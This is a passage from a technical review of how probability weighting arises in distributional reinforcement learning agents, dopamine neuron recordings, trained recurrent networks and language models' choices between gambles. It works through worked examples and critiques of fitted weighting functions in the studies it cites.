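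### Implicit quantile networks

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, removed the fixed list of levels by making the level, τ, an input to the network along with the state. The network evaluates 64 cosine functions of different frequencies at τ, passes the values through a small learned layer, and multiplies its state features by the result. It can then estimate the return at any level, with accuracy that depends on the network's size and amount of training.

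This design does not force the return at level 0.9 to be at least as high as the return at level 0.8. If the outputs cross, a gamble's jump no longer has one clear location. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes crossings when training its own quantile network.

To choose an action, an implicit quantile network averages its outputs at randomly drawn quantile levels (32 in the 2018 experiments), which makes its choices noisy. If a gamble offers a 1% chance of $100, there is a 72% chance (0.99^32) that none of the 32 draws lands above 0.99, and then the agent values the gamble at zero and takes a sure $0.50 instead. The gamble is worth $1 on average, so the agent can look as if it underweights rare events even when the network has learned the distribution perfectly.

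Drawing the quantile levels unevenly makes the agent sensitive to risk without changing the network. An agent that draws all its levels from between 0 and 0.1 averages only the worst tenth of its returns, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.1. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same method for an agent that predicts costs, but draws from the top of the range because high costs are the bad outcomes. Both averages are distortion risk measures, which average outcomes after transforming their cumulative probabilities.

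### The prospect-theory setting works backwards

One of the distortions in the 2018 paper is Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function with an exponent of 0.71, a value the paper takes from Wu and Gonzalez. The program draws a quantile level uniformly between 0 and 1 and passes it through the function, so the weight on the best 10% of returns is the chance that the transformed level exceeds 0.9. The function turns 0.97 into about 0.90, so only about 3% of draws exceed 0.9 after the transformation, and the agent values a 10% chance of $100 at about $3. Applying the function to the 10% probability itself would give about $17.

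Dabney and colleagues treat passing quantile levels through a function as equivalent to weighting the quantiles by that function, but it actually weights them by the function's inverse. This matters little for CVaR, because drawing from the lowest levels still does what a risk-averse designer wants. The inverse of an inverse-S curve, however, is S-shaped. Dabney and colleagues observe that their prospect-theory setting reduces the influence of both tails of the distribution, whereas prospect theory describes people as giving the tails more influence.

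To get human-like weighting, a programmer has to either sample through the inverse function or compute a weight for each level on a grid. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework* uses a grid.

### What the distortions did in Atari games

The 2018 paper compared these settings on six Atari games: Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders. It evaluated every agent by its undistorted average score, regardless of the distortion used in training.

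Two risk-averse agents did much better than the undistorted one on Asterix and Assault. The more risk-averse of the two, with CVaR at level 0.1, lost some performance on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking agent did significantly worse than the undistorted one on three of the six games and never clearly better. The agent with the prospect-theory setting performed almost identically to the undistorted one. Over the full set of 57 games, the undistorted agent's median score was 218% of a human player's, compared with 193% for the version with fixed levels.

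Dabney and colleagues leave open why risk aversion helped, but suggest that it may encourage an agent to stay alive longer, which earns more points in many games. The experiment shows that a distortion at the choice step changes how an agent plays. It provides little evidence about human-like weighting, because no agent in the comparison overweighted both tails. It also doesn't test how accurate the learned distributions were.

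### Transforming payoffs or transforming probabilities

Expected utility transforms the payoffs and leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a distortion risk measure does the reverse. A quantile network pairs quantile levels with returns, so curved utility changes the returns and probability weighting changes the levels.

Dabney and colleagues trace this symmetry to the economist Menahem Yaari, who in 1987 replaced the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Independence requires an agent that prefers gamble X to gamble Y to also prefer a coin toss between X and a third gamble Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. Yaari's axiom mixes the payoffs instead. It requires the agent to prefer the gamble whose return at each quantile level is halfway between the returns of X and Z to the gamble built the same way from Y and Z. An agent that obeys this axiom is linear in payoffs and can be nonlinear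 in cumulative probabilities.

The 2018 paper calls the two approaches "fundamentally equivalent" and says that the utility function and the distortion are inverses of each other. This is exactly right for a gamble that pays $1 with probability p. The agent with curved utility (u(x) = √x) and the agent with probability weighting (w(p) = p²) both value it at p² dollars, and squaring is the inverse of taking the square root. But these two agents value a gamble differently once it has a second prize, so the equivalence doesn't extend to all gambles.

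The weighting agent and the curved-utility agent also respond differently to a guaranteed bonus. Both value a 50% chance of $100 at $25. If every outcome increases by $100, the weighting agent's value rises by $100, to $125, while the curved-utility agent's rises to about $146. A researcher can run this test on a reinforcement learning agent by adding a constant to the final reward and retraining it.

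### Whether the learned distribution stays undistorted

An implicit quantile network is trained on uniformly sampled quantile levels, and the distortion affects only which action the agent takes and which next action is used to compute the training target. With enough data, the network therefore learns the true distribution of returns under the distorted policy. It can represent a 10% chance of $100 accurately even when the agent does not take the bet.

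The learned return distribution still depends on the policy. Suppose a state leads to a choice between a sure $5 and a 10% chance of $100. A risk-neutral agent will take the gamble, so its network should predict a 10% chance of $100 from the earlier state. An agent using CVaR at level 0.1 will take the $5, so its network should predict a certain $5. Both predictions are correct, but a researcher who compared the second with the odds in the environment might think the network had reduced the 10% chance to zero.

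The policy also determines what data the agent learns from. An agent that avoids a gamble rarely sees its outcomes and may estimate them badly. The risk level can also change during training, in which case the agent learns partly from data it gathered with a different attitude to risk. In an example from *DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023), an agent learning to balance a pole on a cart did best when its CVaR level rose from 0.1 to 0.9 and then fell back to 0.1.

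Other designs put the distortion into what the network learns. In *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the levels in the loss come from the distorted distribution too, including those for the bootstrap targets. If the distortion squares each level, a 10% chance of $100 in one state enters the targets for the state before it as a 5.1% chance. One step further back, it becomes 2.6%. This is a distorted code in the strict sense, since the network stores the wrong distribution and every later computation inherits it. (In that paper the distortion fades as the agent explores less, so the error should shrink late in training.)

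Agents that learn a single value per action face the same design choice. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), the agents learn payoffs by ordinary Q-learning and apply prospect theory when choosing. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) instead applies prospect theory to the learning target, so the stored values are already distorted and the distortion compounds over successive steps. With the 1992 weighting function and linear value, a 25% chance of $100 is worth about $29 in one step. If the same gamble is split into two successive 50% chances, the weighting applies at each step and the value is $100 × 0.42 × 0.42, or about $18.

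*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) separates the learned distribution from the distortion most cleanly. Its model learns, for a fixed policy, the distribution over how much time the agent will spend in each state, without any information about rewards. A researcher can then supply a reward function, compute the distribution of returns, and apply any risk measure to it without further training. The policy and data are already fixed, so the risk measure can't affect them. But the practical version represents the distribution with a limited number of equally likely possibilities, so it can round small probabilities just as the five-output agent does.

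### Optimising the wrong objective

Even with an accurate distribution and the intended weighting, the agent may not do what its designer wanted. A designer usually cares about the risk of the total return from the start of an episode, but an implicit quantile network applies its risk measure separately in each state, and only to future returns. When the measure is the plain average, this makes no difference. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that for other measures, the updates are not guaranteed to converge to the best policy.

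In their example, the agent makes two decisions in a row. Each time, it can accept a sure loss of 5 or gamble, gaining 100 with probability 0.9 and losing 10 with probability 0.1. The objective is CVaR at level 0.1, the average of the worst tenth of total returns.

At the second decision, the worst tenth of the gamble is −10, so the agent prefers the sure −5. Given that choice, gambling at the first decision would give a worst tenth of −15, and taking the sure loss would give −10. The agent therefore takes both sure losses and ends with −10 every time.

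If the agent gambled twice, it would get 200 with probability 0.81, 90 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01. The worst tenth of these outcomes is made up of the −20 and half of the 90s, and it averages (0.01 × −20 + 0.09 × 90) / 0.1 = 79. (The paper's table gives 7.9, which leaves out the division by 0.1.) The agent has therefore chosen an option worth −10 by the designer's own measure over one worth 79.

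The agent goes wrong because its second decision ignores the outcome of the first gamble. If it loses 10 on that gamble, it is already in the worst tenth of episodes. To improve the average of that tenth, it has to stop being cautious and maximise the ordinary average from there, which means taking the second gamble, worth 89 on average, over the sure −5.

An observer who fitted a weighting function to this agent's total returns would find it more pessimistic than its programmed measure. The extra pessimism comes from applying the weighting function repeatedly, not from the function itself or the code.

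### Repairs that remember past rewards

*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) distinguishes static risk measures, which evaluate the whole return once, from dynamic ones, which re-evaluate the future at each step. A dynamic measure is time-consistent if it never reverses its ranking of two outcomes between steps. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) cites earlier work showing that applying a fixed risk measure at every step in distributional reinforcement learning optimises neither a static nor a dynamic measure.

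Their repair gives the agent two more inputs, the discounted reward it has collected so far and the current discount. It then alternates between two steps. With a concave function h held fixed, the agent learns a policy that maximises the average of h(total return). The algorithm then recomputes h from the new distribution of returns at the start of the episode. For CVaR at level α, maximising h amounts to maximising

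b + (1/α) × average of min(total return − b, 0)

where b is the α-quantile of the return.

In the two-gamble example, b is 90 for an agent that always gambles, so only totals below 90 count as a shortfall. After losing 10, gambling again has an average shortfall of 0.1 × 110 = 11, while the sure loss has a shortfall of 105, so the agent now gambles. The formula gives 90 − 10 × 1.1 = 79, which is the correct value.

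This repair also means that the agent implements the distortion as a utility function over total returns, although the designer specifies it as a transformation of probabilities. A researcher who looked inside the agent for a weighting function applied to levels wouldn't find one, even though the agent is optimising a distortion risk measure.

The method covers only weightings that never give a better return more weight than a worse one, so it can't produce inverse-S weighting, which also overweights the best outcomes. Moghimi and Ku show that the objective never gets worse from one round to the next, but they don't show that it reaches the best possible value. They also report that later work refuted claims that some earlier methods, which adjusted the CVaR level at each step, find the best policy. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) extends static measures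 to agents with separate networks for choosing actions and evaluating them, including agents that learn from a fixed set of past data.

Zhou and colleagues propose a more general fix. For each history of states and actions, their agent learns a return distribution that includes past rewards, and it applies the risk measure to the return of the whole trajectory. They claim that the agent converges to the optimal policy for every distortion risk measure, which would include inverse-S weighting. But they define the optimal policy as deterministic, and with probability weighting the best policy may have to be random.

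For example, under the 1992 function with linear value, a 10% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $44 are each worth about $18.50. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between them has a 5% chance of $100 and a 25% chance of $44, and this combination is worth about $21.40. The value rises because the coin toss splits the chance of winning into smaller probabilities, which get more weight relative to their size. An observer could easily mistake this deliberate randomness for noise in the choice rule.

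### Training a policy on prospect theory directly

Lepel and Barakat prove that some prospect-theory objectives require random policies, and that probability weighting, not curved utility, is the cause. They also point out that the prospect-theory value of a total return has no Bellman equation, so an agent can't compute it step by step. Their policy gradient method avoids this problem by adjusting the policy directly from complete episodes. The policy needs only the state, the time and the reward collected so far, not the full history.

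The guarantees require a weighting function with bounded slope, but Tversky and Kahneman's function has infinite slope at 0 and 1. Lepel and Barakat therefore cut off its two ends and stretch the middle over the whole range. This makes the estimates manageable but changes the function most for very rare events. Even then, they prove convergence only to a policy that small changes can't improve to first order, which may not be the best policy.

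In the simplest test, an agent chooses between a sure 2 and an even chance of 5 or nothing, and then faces the same choice with losses. The trained agent takes the sure gain but gambles on the loss, as people tend to. An agent trained on average reward gambles for the gain, and one trained with a single concave utility function takes the sure option both times. However, curved utility around a reference point is enough to produce the trained agent's choices without probability distortion. With the experiment's utility exponent of 0.6 and linear probability weighting, the sure gain is worth 1.52 and the gamble 1.31, and the order reverses for losses.

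An agent trained this way does not learn a return distribution and then apply a distortion to it. So although the programmer knows which weighting function w was used in training, they don't know whether the network represents distorted probabilities or, if it does, where.

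## Reinforcement learning agents that acquire a distortion in training

An agent trained only to maximise average reward can also behave as if it weights probabilities, although nobody programmed a weighting function into it. The cause may be its learning rule or the outcomes it happened to see. In a large network, the cause may also be small errors that remain when training stops.

### Learning faster from wins than from losses

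Suppose an agent keeps one number V for an action and moves it towards each reward r it receives. The difference r − V is the reward prediction error. Most algorithms multiply every error by the same learning rate, but this agent uses a rate a for positive errors and a rate b for negative ones:

- if r is above V, V rises by a × (r − V)
- if r is below V, V falls by b × (V − r)

If the action pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing, every win gives a positive error and every loss a negative one. The average change in V is p × a × (1 − V) − (1 − p) × b × V. Setting this to zero gives the level at which V settles on average:

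V = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

With equal rates, V = p. With unequal rates, it settles somewhere else, however long the agent trains.

| Chance of winning 1 | V when a = 2b | V when b = 2a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The agent with a = 2b values a 10% chance of $100 at about $18, much as a person might, but it also overvalues the 90% chance, which people tend to undervalue. The formula implies that V/(1 − V) = (a/b) × p/(1 − p), so unequal rates add a constant ln(a/b) to the log-odds, and this constant is 0.69 when a = 2b. An inverse-S curve would require compressed log-odds, but a constant shift moves them all in the same direction, so this agent overweights every probability between 0 and 1, and an agent with b = 2a underweights every one.

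The agent stores only V, so it has no separate representation of probability that could be distorted. If the prize doubles, it has to learn a new V from experience. A larger network could contain an accurate representation of p and still learn a biased V from it.

In most choice tests, unequal learning rates look like probability weighting and not like curved utility, because V is proportional to the prize and rises by $100 when $100 is added to every outcome. V matches the rank-dependent value for gambles with two prizes, but not for gambles with three. If $100, $60 and $0 are equally likely, V settles at $65 for the agent with a = 2b, with a weight of 0.5 on the $100. If the middle prize rises to $70, V settles at $68, and the weight on the $100 drops to 0.4, because $70 is now above V and also gets the faster rate. Under rank dependence, the best prize would keep its weight of 0.5, and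 the two gambles would be worth $68 and $71.

A bonus for uncertainty can have a similar effect. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* describes a model in which two pathways in the brain learn the mean of a reward and its mean deviation, the average distance from the mean. An agent that added half the mean deviation to the mean would also overweight every chance, valuing a 10% chance of $1 at $0.19, an even chance at $0.75 and a 90% chance at $0.99.

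### Rare events the agent has not seen

An agent with equal learning rates can still undervalue a rare prize because it has never received one. If the prize has a probability of 0.05, 36% of agents will not receive it in 20 draws (0.95^20). Another 38% will receive it exactly once, which gives the correct frequency, and the other 26% will receive it more often and overestimate its probability. If every agent makes 20 draws, these errors cancel out, and the average estimate is 0.05.

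Chance errors in an agent's estimates do not cancel out when those estimates determine what the agent tries next. Suppose an agent can take a sure $3 or a 5% chance of $100, which is worth $5 on average. It starts with the correct estimate of $5, uses a learning rate of 0.1 for both positive and negative prediction errors, and always takes the option it values more. There is a 77% chance that it loses its first five gambles, which lowers its estimate to $2.95. It then takes the $3 every time, so it sees no more outcomes from the gamble and never corrects the estimate.

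An agent that wins early overestimates the gamble, but it keeps gambling and its later losses bring the estimate down, so only underestimates last. With enough trials, every agent of this kind will have a losing streak long enough to make it stop gambling.

These agents have a wrong belief about how much the gamble pays, which makes them seem to underweight a 5% chance. More evidence can correct that belief, but it doesn't remove the effect of a weighting function. A researcher can therefore make the agent take the gamble several thousand more times with a very small learning rate, then remeasure the price it puts on the gamble. The price will approach $5 if the agent had merely been unlucky, but it will stay wrong if the agent learns at unequal rates or applies a weighting function. Gambles with three prizes can then help separate those last two explanations.

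### Dopamine neurons with different asymmetries

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, so neuroscientists interpret their activity as a reward prediction error. In the classical theory, all of these neurons compare the reward with the same prediction, the average reward. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson et al., 2020) proposed that neurons differ in how much weight they give to positive errors relative to negative ones. Some would then learn optimistic predictions and others pessimistic ones, and together these predictions would describe the whole distribution of rewards, as the outputs of a quantile network do.

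They tested this on existing recordings from mice. In one task, six mice received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each of 40 neurons, the researchers found the reversal point, the amount at which the neuron's firing changed from below its normal rate to above it. Five microlitres significantly raised the firing of 13 neurons and lowered that of 10. The researchers also measured how steeply each neuron responded to positive and negative errors. The ratio a/(a + b) averaged 0.48 but differed reliably between neurons, and neurons with higher ratios had higher reversal points, as the theory predicts.

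In the other task, five different mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a fixed amount of water. By the formula above, if a neuron has a = 2b, its response to the 50% odour should be 63% of the way from its response to the 10% odour to its response to the 90% odour. For a neuron with b = 2a, the figure is 37%. Of 31 neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic in this sense and 9 were significantly pessimistic. Chance alone would produce about 3 significant results in total.

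The population can be unbiased even though the individual predictions are biased. Dabney and colleagues decoded reward probabilities close to the true ones from the neurons' responses to the odours. A readout that averaged optimistic and pessimistic neurons could produce a mild inverse-S curve, as averaging does in a quantile network with a smoothed loss. How later brain areas use these signals is an open question, according to *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020).

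The odour task used one size of reward, so curved utility for water can't explain why a neuron responds differently to the three odours. But with reward size fixed, value varied only with probability, so the responses could reflect value and not probability. The mice also made no choices between gambles, so there was no behavioural weighting function to compare with the neurons' responses.

The asymmetry could have other sources. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, point out that dopamine neurons normally fire very slowly, so they have little room to signal a negative error by firing less. A neuron could therefore respond asymmetrically even if the brain learned equally from positive and negative errors. The low firing rate alone doesn't explain why the asymmetry predicts the reversal point, unless the compressed signal also drives learning.

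*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* proposes that normalised responses to reward produce the asymmetry. This mechanism is compatible with the distributional theory, but curved responses to reward make the results harder to interpret. If a neuron's error is u(r) − u(V), where u is a curved function, V settles where u(V) equals the average of u(r). This value of V is the certainty equivalent for an expected utility agent with linear probability weighting. Neurons that seem to learn at different rates could instead have different utility curves.

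It also matters which neurons send signals to which part of the brain. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* found that the bias towards positive or negative errors varied across regions of the striatum. According to the paper, linking this variation to distributional learning would take more specific tests. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, likewise found that different populations of dopamine neurons carry different information about reward. If one region received only optimistic signals, its predictions could have the constant shift in log-odds, even if optimistic and pessimistic signals were balanced across the whole population.

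A model's overall estimate can also be unbiased when its components are biased. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* includes a model that updates two sets of values from a shared error based on their sum. Each set has one learning rate for positive errors and another for negative errors. If the two positive-error rates add up to the same total as the two negative-error rates, the sum of the values settles at the correct average.

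### A later test in monkeys

Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, looked for the same pattern in macaques. In their first data set, monkeys chose between pictures that signalled different chances of a fixed reward. They analysed the 41 of 213 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex whose activity followed reward prediction errors. These neurons' firing rates were nonlinear in the probability of reward, and the shape of the curve varied from neuron to neuron. The reversal points were correlated between two halves of the data (0.44) and between two sets of pictures (0.41), so a preference for certain images can't account for the result.

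The second data set tested learning more directly because the values of the pictures kept changing. A model that gave each neuron separate learning rates and response strengths for positive and negative errors predicted the firing of 94 neurons better than simpler models did. These data are closer to the agent with unequal learning rates than the mouse data are, because the researchers measured response strength in the mice, not learning speed.

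Muller and colleagues found no consistent diversity in the other two prefrontal regions they examined, possibly because fewer neurons there tracked prediction errors. They also note that normalisation could produce the nonlinear responses.

These neurons signalled prediction errors, and the analysis used only trials with a fixed reward, so their nonlinear responses to probability don't show that they encode probability in distorted form. The monkeys' choices can't reveal a weighting function either. In the first task, they picked the more likely of two equal rewards 98% of the time, which an agent with any increasing weighting function would do.

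### Networks trained on economic choices

With artificial networks, researchers can set the reward exactly and see which risk attitudes training produces. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained 20 recurrent networks on five choice tasks using proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Each network had 256 units, 80% of them excitatory and 20% inhibitory, to resemble the cortex. In the risky task, a network chose between quantities of two goods, each with its own probability of being delivered. It received the quantities and probabilities as numbers, so it didn't have to estimate the probabilities from experience. The reward was proportional to the quantity, which made the best policy linear in both quantity and probability.

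Battista and colleagues fitted the choices with a logistic rule in which an offer's value was

relative value of the good × quantity × probability^γ

An exponent γ below 1 means the network is risk seeking, and one above 1 means it is risk averse. The exponent averaged about 1 but ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 across networks. At these extremes, a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.57 and 0.44, respectively. Each network had a similar exponent in all the tasks that involved probabilities.

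Battista and colleagues attribute these differences to chance factors such as the initial weights and the order of trials. Training ended once a network completed 99% of trials and chose the better offer in at least 90% of them, so a network with a mild distortion could still meet both criteria.

The distortion may have been in quantity rather than probability, because the fit assumed that quantity was linear. For offers of a single good, an exponent of 0.8 on probability predicts the same choices as linear probability with an exponent of 1.25 on quantity. Another task could have separated the two explanations, because it offered bundles whose value was the sum of two goods, but the analysis kept quantity linear there too. The fit also can't detect inverse-S weighting, because the curve p^γ never crosses the diagonal.

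Battista and colleagues related the activity of the networks' units to the values of the offers and to the choice, but not to probability alone, so they didn't measure how the units encode probability. When they removed the recurrent connections, the product of quantity and probability explained the remaining activity better than the sum of the two. The input stage therefore already approximates multiplication, which the units have to build from sums and thresholds. An imperfect approximation could produce an exponent different from 1 even though the probability input is accurate. The distortion would then arise where the network combines probability with payoff.

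In these networks, the input weights for an offer's quantity and probability were highly correlated, so units that respond strongly to one tend to respond strongly to the other. This might make a separate probability code hard to find.

Battista and colleagues suggest that networks trained on skewed rewards would become risk averse through changes in the input weights that distort the representation of probability. They haven't tested this. In another experiment, they trained 50 networks in which one good was worth between one and five times as much as the other. The average input weight for that good's quantity closely tracked the relative value inferred from the network's choices (R² = 0.84). A similar experiment could test the prediction by varying the skew of the rewards and measuring the weights on the probability input. But larger weights alone wouldn't prove a distortion, since they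 multiply every probability by the same factor and the later circuit could compensate.

### Agents and patients inflating balloons

In the Balloon Analog Risk Task, a player inflates a balloon and can stop at any time to collect points for its size, but earns nothing if it pops first. In the preprint *Low-dimensional factorized neural computations underlie risk-adaptive choices*, Price, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained 400 recurrent agents on a version of this task and compared them with people. In each block of 50 balloons, the popping sizes clustered around a new average that the agent couldn't see, so it had to infer the risk from experience.

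The researchers grouped the agents by the activity of their recurrent units. About 57% belonged to a group they called Bimodal, which tended to stop early when balloons popped at small sizes and to inflate much further when balloons popped at large ones. Another 15%, the Explorers, adjusted slowly over the 50 balloons. The researchers set aside the rest, which were a mixture. Bimodal agents scored more points without popping significantly more balloons.

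These differences don't show that any agent weighted probabilities, because Price and colleagues varied the payoffs. The reward for a balloon of size s was s^h, with h between 1 and 2, and in some conditions popping carried a penalty. They also varied whether the agent received the last reward as an input, and trained ten agents in each of the resulting 40 conditions.

Suppose the popping size averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The balloon survives to size 0.50 with probability 0.98 and to 0.55 with probability 0.84. When h = 1 and popping has no penalty, stopping at 0.50 is worth 0.489 and stopping at 0.55 is worth 0.463, so an undistorted agent stops at 0.50. When h = 2, the values are 0.244 and 0.255, so the agent should continue to 0.55. An agent with h = 1 that learned the value of each stopping size with a = 2b would also continue to 0.55, because it would value the two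 sizes at 0.494 and 0.503. An observer therefore can't tell from the stopping size whether the payoff or the learning rule is the cause.

Price and colleagues looked for the direction in which the agents' network activity varied with average balloon size. A larger average means both a larger possible reward and a lower chance of popping at any given size, so this direction combines payoff and probability. In Bimodal agents, it was closely aligned with the main direction of variation in the network's activity, at an average angle of 28 degrees, compared with 69 degrees in Explorers. The researchers didn't look for a probability code in the activity or fit a weighting function.

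In the human part of the study, 44 epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes completed 47 sessions. Their balloons came in three colours with different average popping sizes. The researchers classified 38 sessions as Bimodal and 9 as Explorer, and pooled the 597 recorded neurons by group. In the Bimodal group, the neurons' combined activity separated the colours in order of average popping size, as it did in the Bimodal agents. The Explorer group showed no such order.

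The comparison with the agents is weaker than it sounds. Only 4.2% of neurons in the Bimodal group and 5.6% in the Explorer group individually distinguished the balloon categories, about as many as would be expected by chance at a 5% significance threshold. The groups also differed in size, with 473 neurons in the Bimodal group and 124 in the Explorer group. To check whether this imbalance explained the difference between the groups, Price and colleagues drew smaller samples from the Bimodal group and compared each with the Explorers. The full Bimodal group was more similar to the Explorers than the smaller samples were, but this doesn't show that the two groups differ. Shuffling neurons between the groups would have tested that more directly.

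## What language models' choices show about probability weighting

A language model could learn a weighting function from its training text, which describes many human choices under risk. To test this, researchers have given language models gambles similar to those Kahneman and Tversky gave people. The prompt usually states the probabilities, so unlucky samples can't explain a distortion. Even so, the fitted weighting curves range from inverse-S to straight to S-shaped, and much of this variation comes from how the experiments were designed.

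### Early models

The first results are from models that are now obsolete. Ross and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo 56 gambling problems, 100 times each, and fitted the 1992 functions to the models' certainty equivalents. They found no distortion of probabilities for gains in either model. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo had a more pronounced inverse-S curve than humans do.

The loss curve is less trustworthy than the gain curves. GPT-4 Turbo evaluated losses less reliably than GPT-4 did, and it sometimes made riskier choices than its stated strategy implied. Some of the distortion in the fitted loss curve may therefore be noise.

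The preprint *Nonlinear Transformation of Probabilities by Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 underweighted small probabilities and overweighted large ones when choosing between a sure outcome and a lottery with two outcomes. People tend to show this S-shaped weighting when they learn the odds from experience, and an inverse-S shape when they are told the odds. In the same tasks, GPT-3.5 was risk seeking and Claude 3 had a strong recency bias, a pull towards the latest information.

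The two results for GPT-4 could both be right, since one comes from certainty equivalents and the other from choices between a lottery and a sure outcome. An agent that prefers options likely to pay something would accept most 90% gambles and reject most 10% gambles, whatever the prizes. A weighting function fitted to its choices would look S-shaped, even though the agent didn't use one to choose.

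### Reasoning models choose by expected value

The largest recent comparison separates models by training. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people the same three pairs of gambles, once as gains and once as losses:

- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or a sure 3,500
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4

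They varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice, and gave each model each version ten times. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which learn in training to work through a problem before answering, chose much as an expected-value maximiser would. The correlation between a model's choices and the maximiser's was between 0.86 and 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

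Conversational models were not especially human-like either. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human choices most closely, with a correlation of only 0.42. The models' answers also depended heavily on which option came first and on whether the amounts were gains or losses, while people's answers were more consistent across both.

Several open models come in two versions, which helps to isolate the cause. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B chose by expected value far more than the ordinary version, and Ge and colleagues found the same with Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. In the Olmo family, the gap was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and later stages made no systematic difference. Ge and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of model may diverge during supervised fine-tuning.

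Merely asking a model to reason may not have the same effect. When Ross and colleagues told GPT-4 to think step by step, its value function barely moved towards a rational one.

### Opposite weighting curves from the same choices

Ge and colleagues also fitted a power utility function and Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function to the choices. GPT-5.1 and Olmo-3-7B-Think both chose almost exactly by expected value, but their fitted weighting functions were distorted in opposite directions. For GPT-5.1, the utility exponent was 0.87 and the weighting exponent g was 0.81, which means mild inverse-S weighting. For Olmo-3-7B-Think, the exponents were 1.33 and 1.16, which means it underweights small probabilities.

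The table shows how this can happen. Each number is the value of the first option divided by the value of the second, for gains.

| First option, or second option | GPT-5.1's fit (0.87, g = 0.81) | Expected value (1, g = 1) | Olmo-3-7B-Think's fit (1.33, g = 1.16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% of 100, or 34% of 96 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 80% of 5,000, or a sure 3,500 | 1.005 | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| 20% of 4, or 10% of 7 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

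Every number is above 1, so all three agents prefer the first option in every pair for gains and the second for losses. The agents therefore can't be distinguished by their choices on three pairs of single-prize gambles. The fitting procedure selects one set of values based on tiny differences in how strongly each set predicts the choices.

The human estimates are just as fragile. The human g was 0.13 with one noise parameter for all choices and a separate parameter for loss aversion, and 0.79 with separate noise parameters for gains and losses. The lower value makes no sense, because it gives a 1% chance more weight (about 0.019) than an even chance (0.009). The higher value rests on little evidence. The noise parameter for losses went to its limit, where the model predicts random choices between losses, so only three pairs of gains were left to determine three parameters.

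Ge and colleagues warn that their parameters can have this kind of problem and recommend relying on the qualitative comparisons. Their division between reasoning and conversational models appears in the raw choices, so it doesn't depend on the fitted functions. But the experiment gives no usable estimate of w for either group.

### Lists of outcomes instead of stated odds

In another condition, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. This resembles a decision from experience, except that the model gets all the outcomes at once and doesn't choose what to sample. With the lists, people's choices moved closer to expected value, while language models' choices moved away from it. The shift was moderate for the leading reasoning models, large for conversational models, and substantial for open reasoning models. Among the open models, larger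 ones shifted more sharply than smaller ones but stayed closer to expected value.

For GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, g was between 0.81 and 0.84 with stated odds and between 0.99 and 1.00 with lists. This could mean that the models distort probabilities they read but not frequencies they count. A simpler explanation is that the lists constrained the fit more tightly. Each base pair came with eight different sets of histories, whose frequencies differed because of random sampling. If the fit used those frequencies, it was based on 24 pairs in each frame instead of three, and far fewer combinations of utility and weighting would match the choices.

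As in any decision from experience, the choices must be judged against the frequencies in the lists, not the underlying odds. This matters because, in the closest pair, the option with the lower expected value does better in nearly half of all 20-outcome histories.

With lists, the conversational models had g values from 0.72 to 0.98, which suggests that some of them overweight rare outcomes. But the fitted functions predicted their choices poorly, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58, and for two of the four models a noise parameter was at its lower limit. The models may be miscounting the list, favouring one position or weighting probabilities, and the fit doesn't show which.

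### A distortion parameter that measures consistency

In another comparison, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found strong probability distortion in every model they tested. They gave the Cambridge Gambling Task to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and to 120 people. In each of 64 rounds, the player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, with a coin hidden in one of them. The player guesses the colour of that box and stakes 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their points on the guess.

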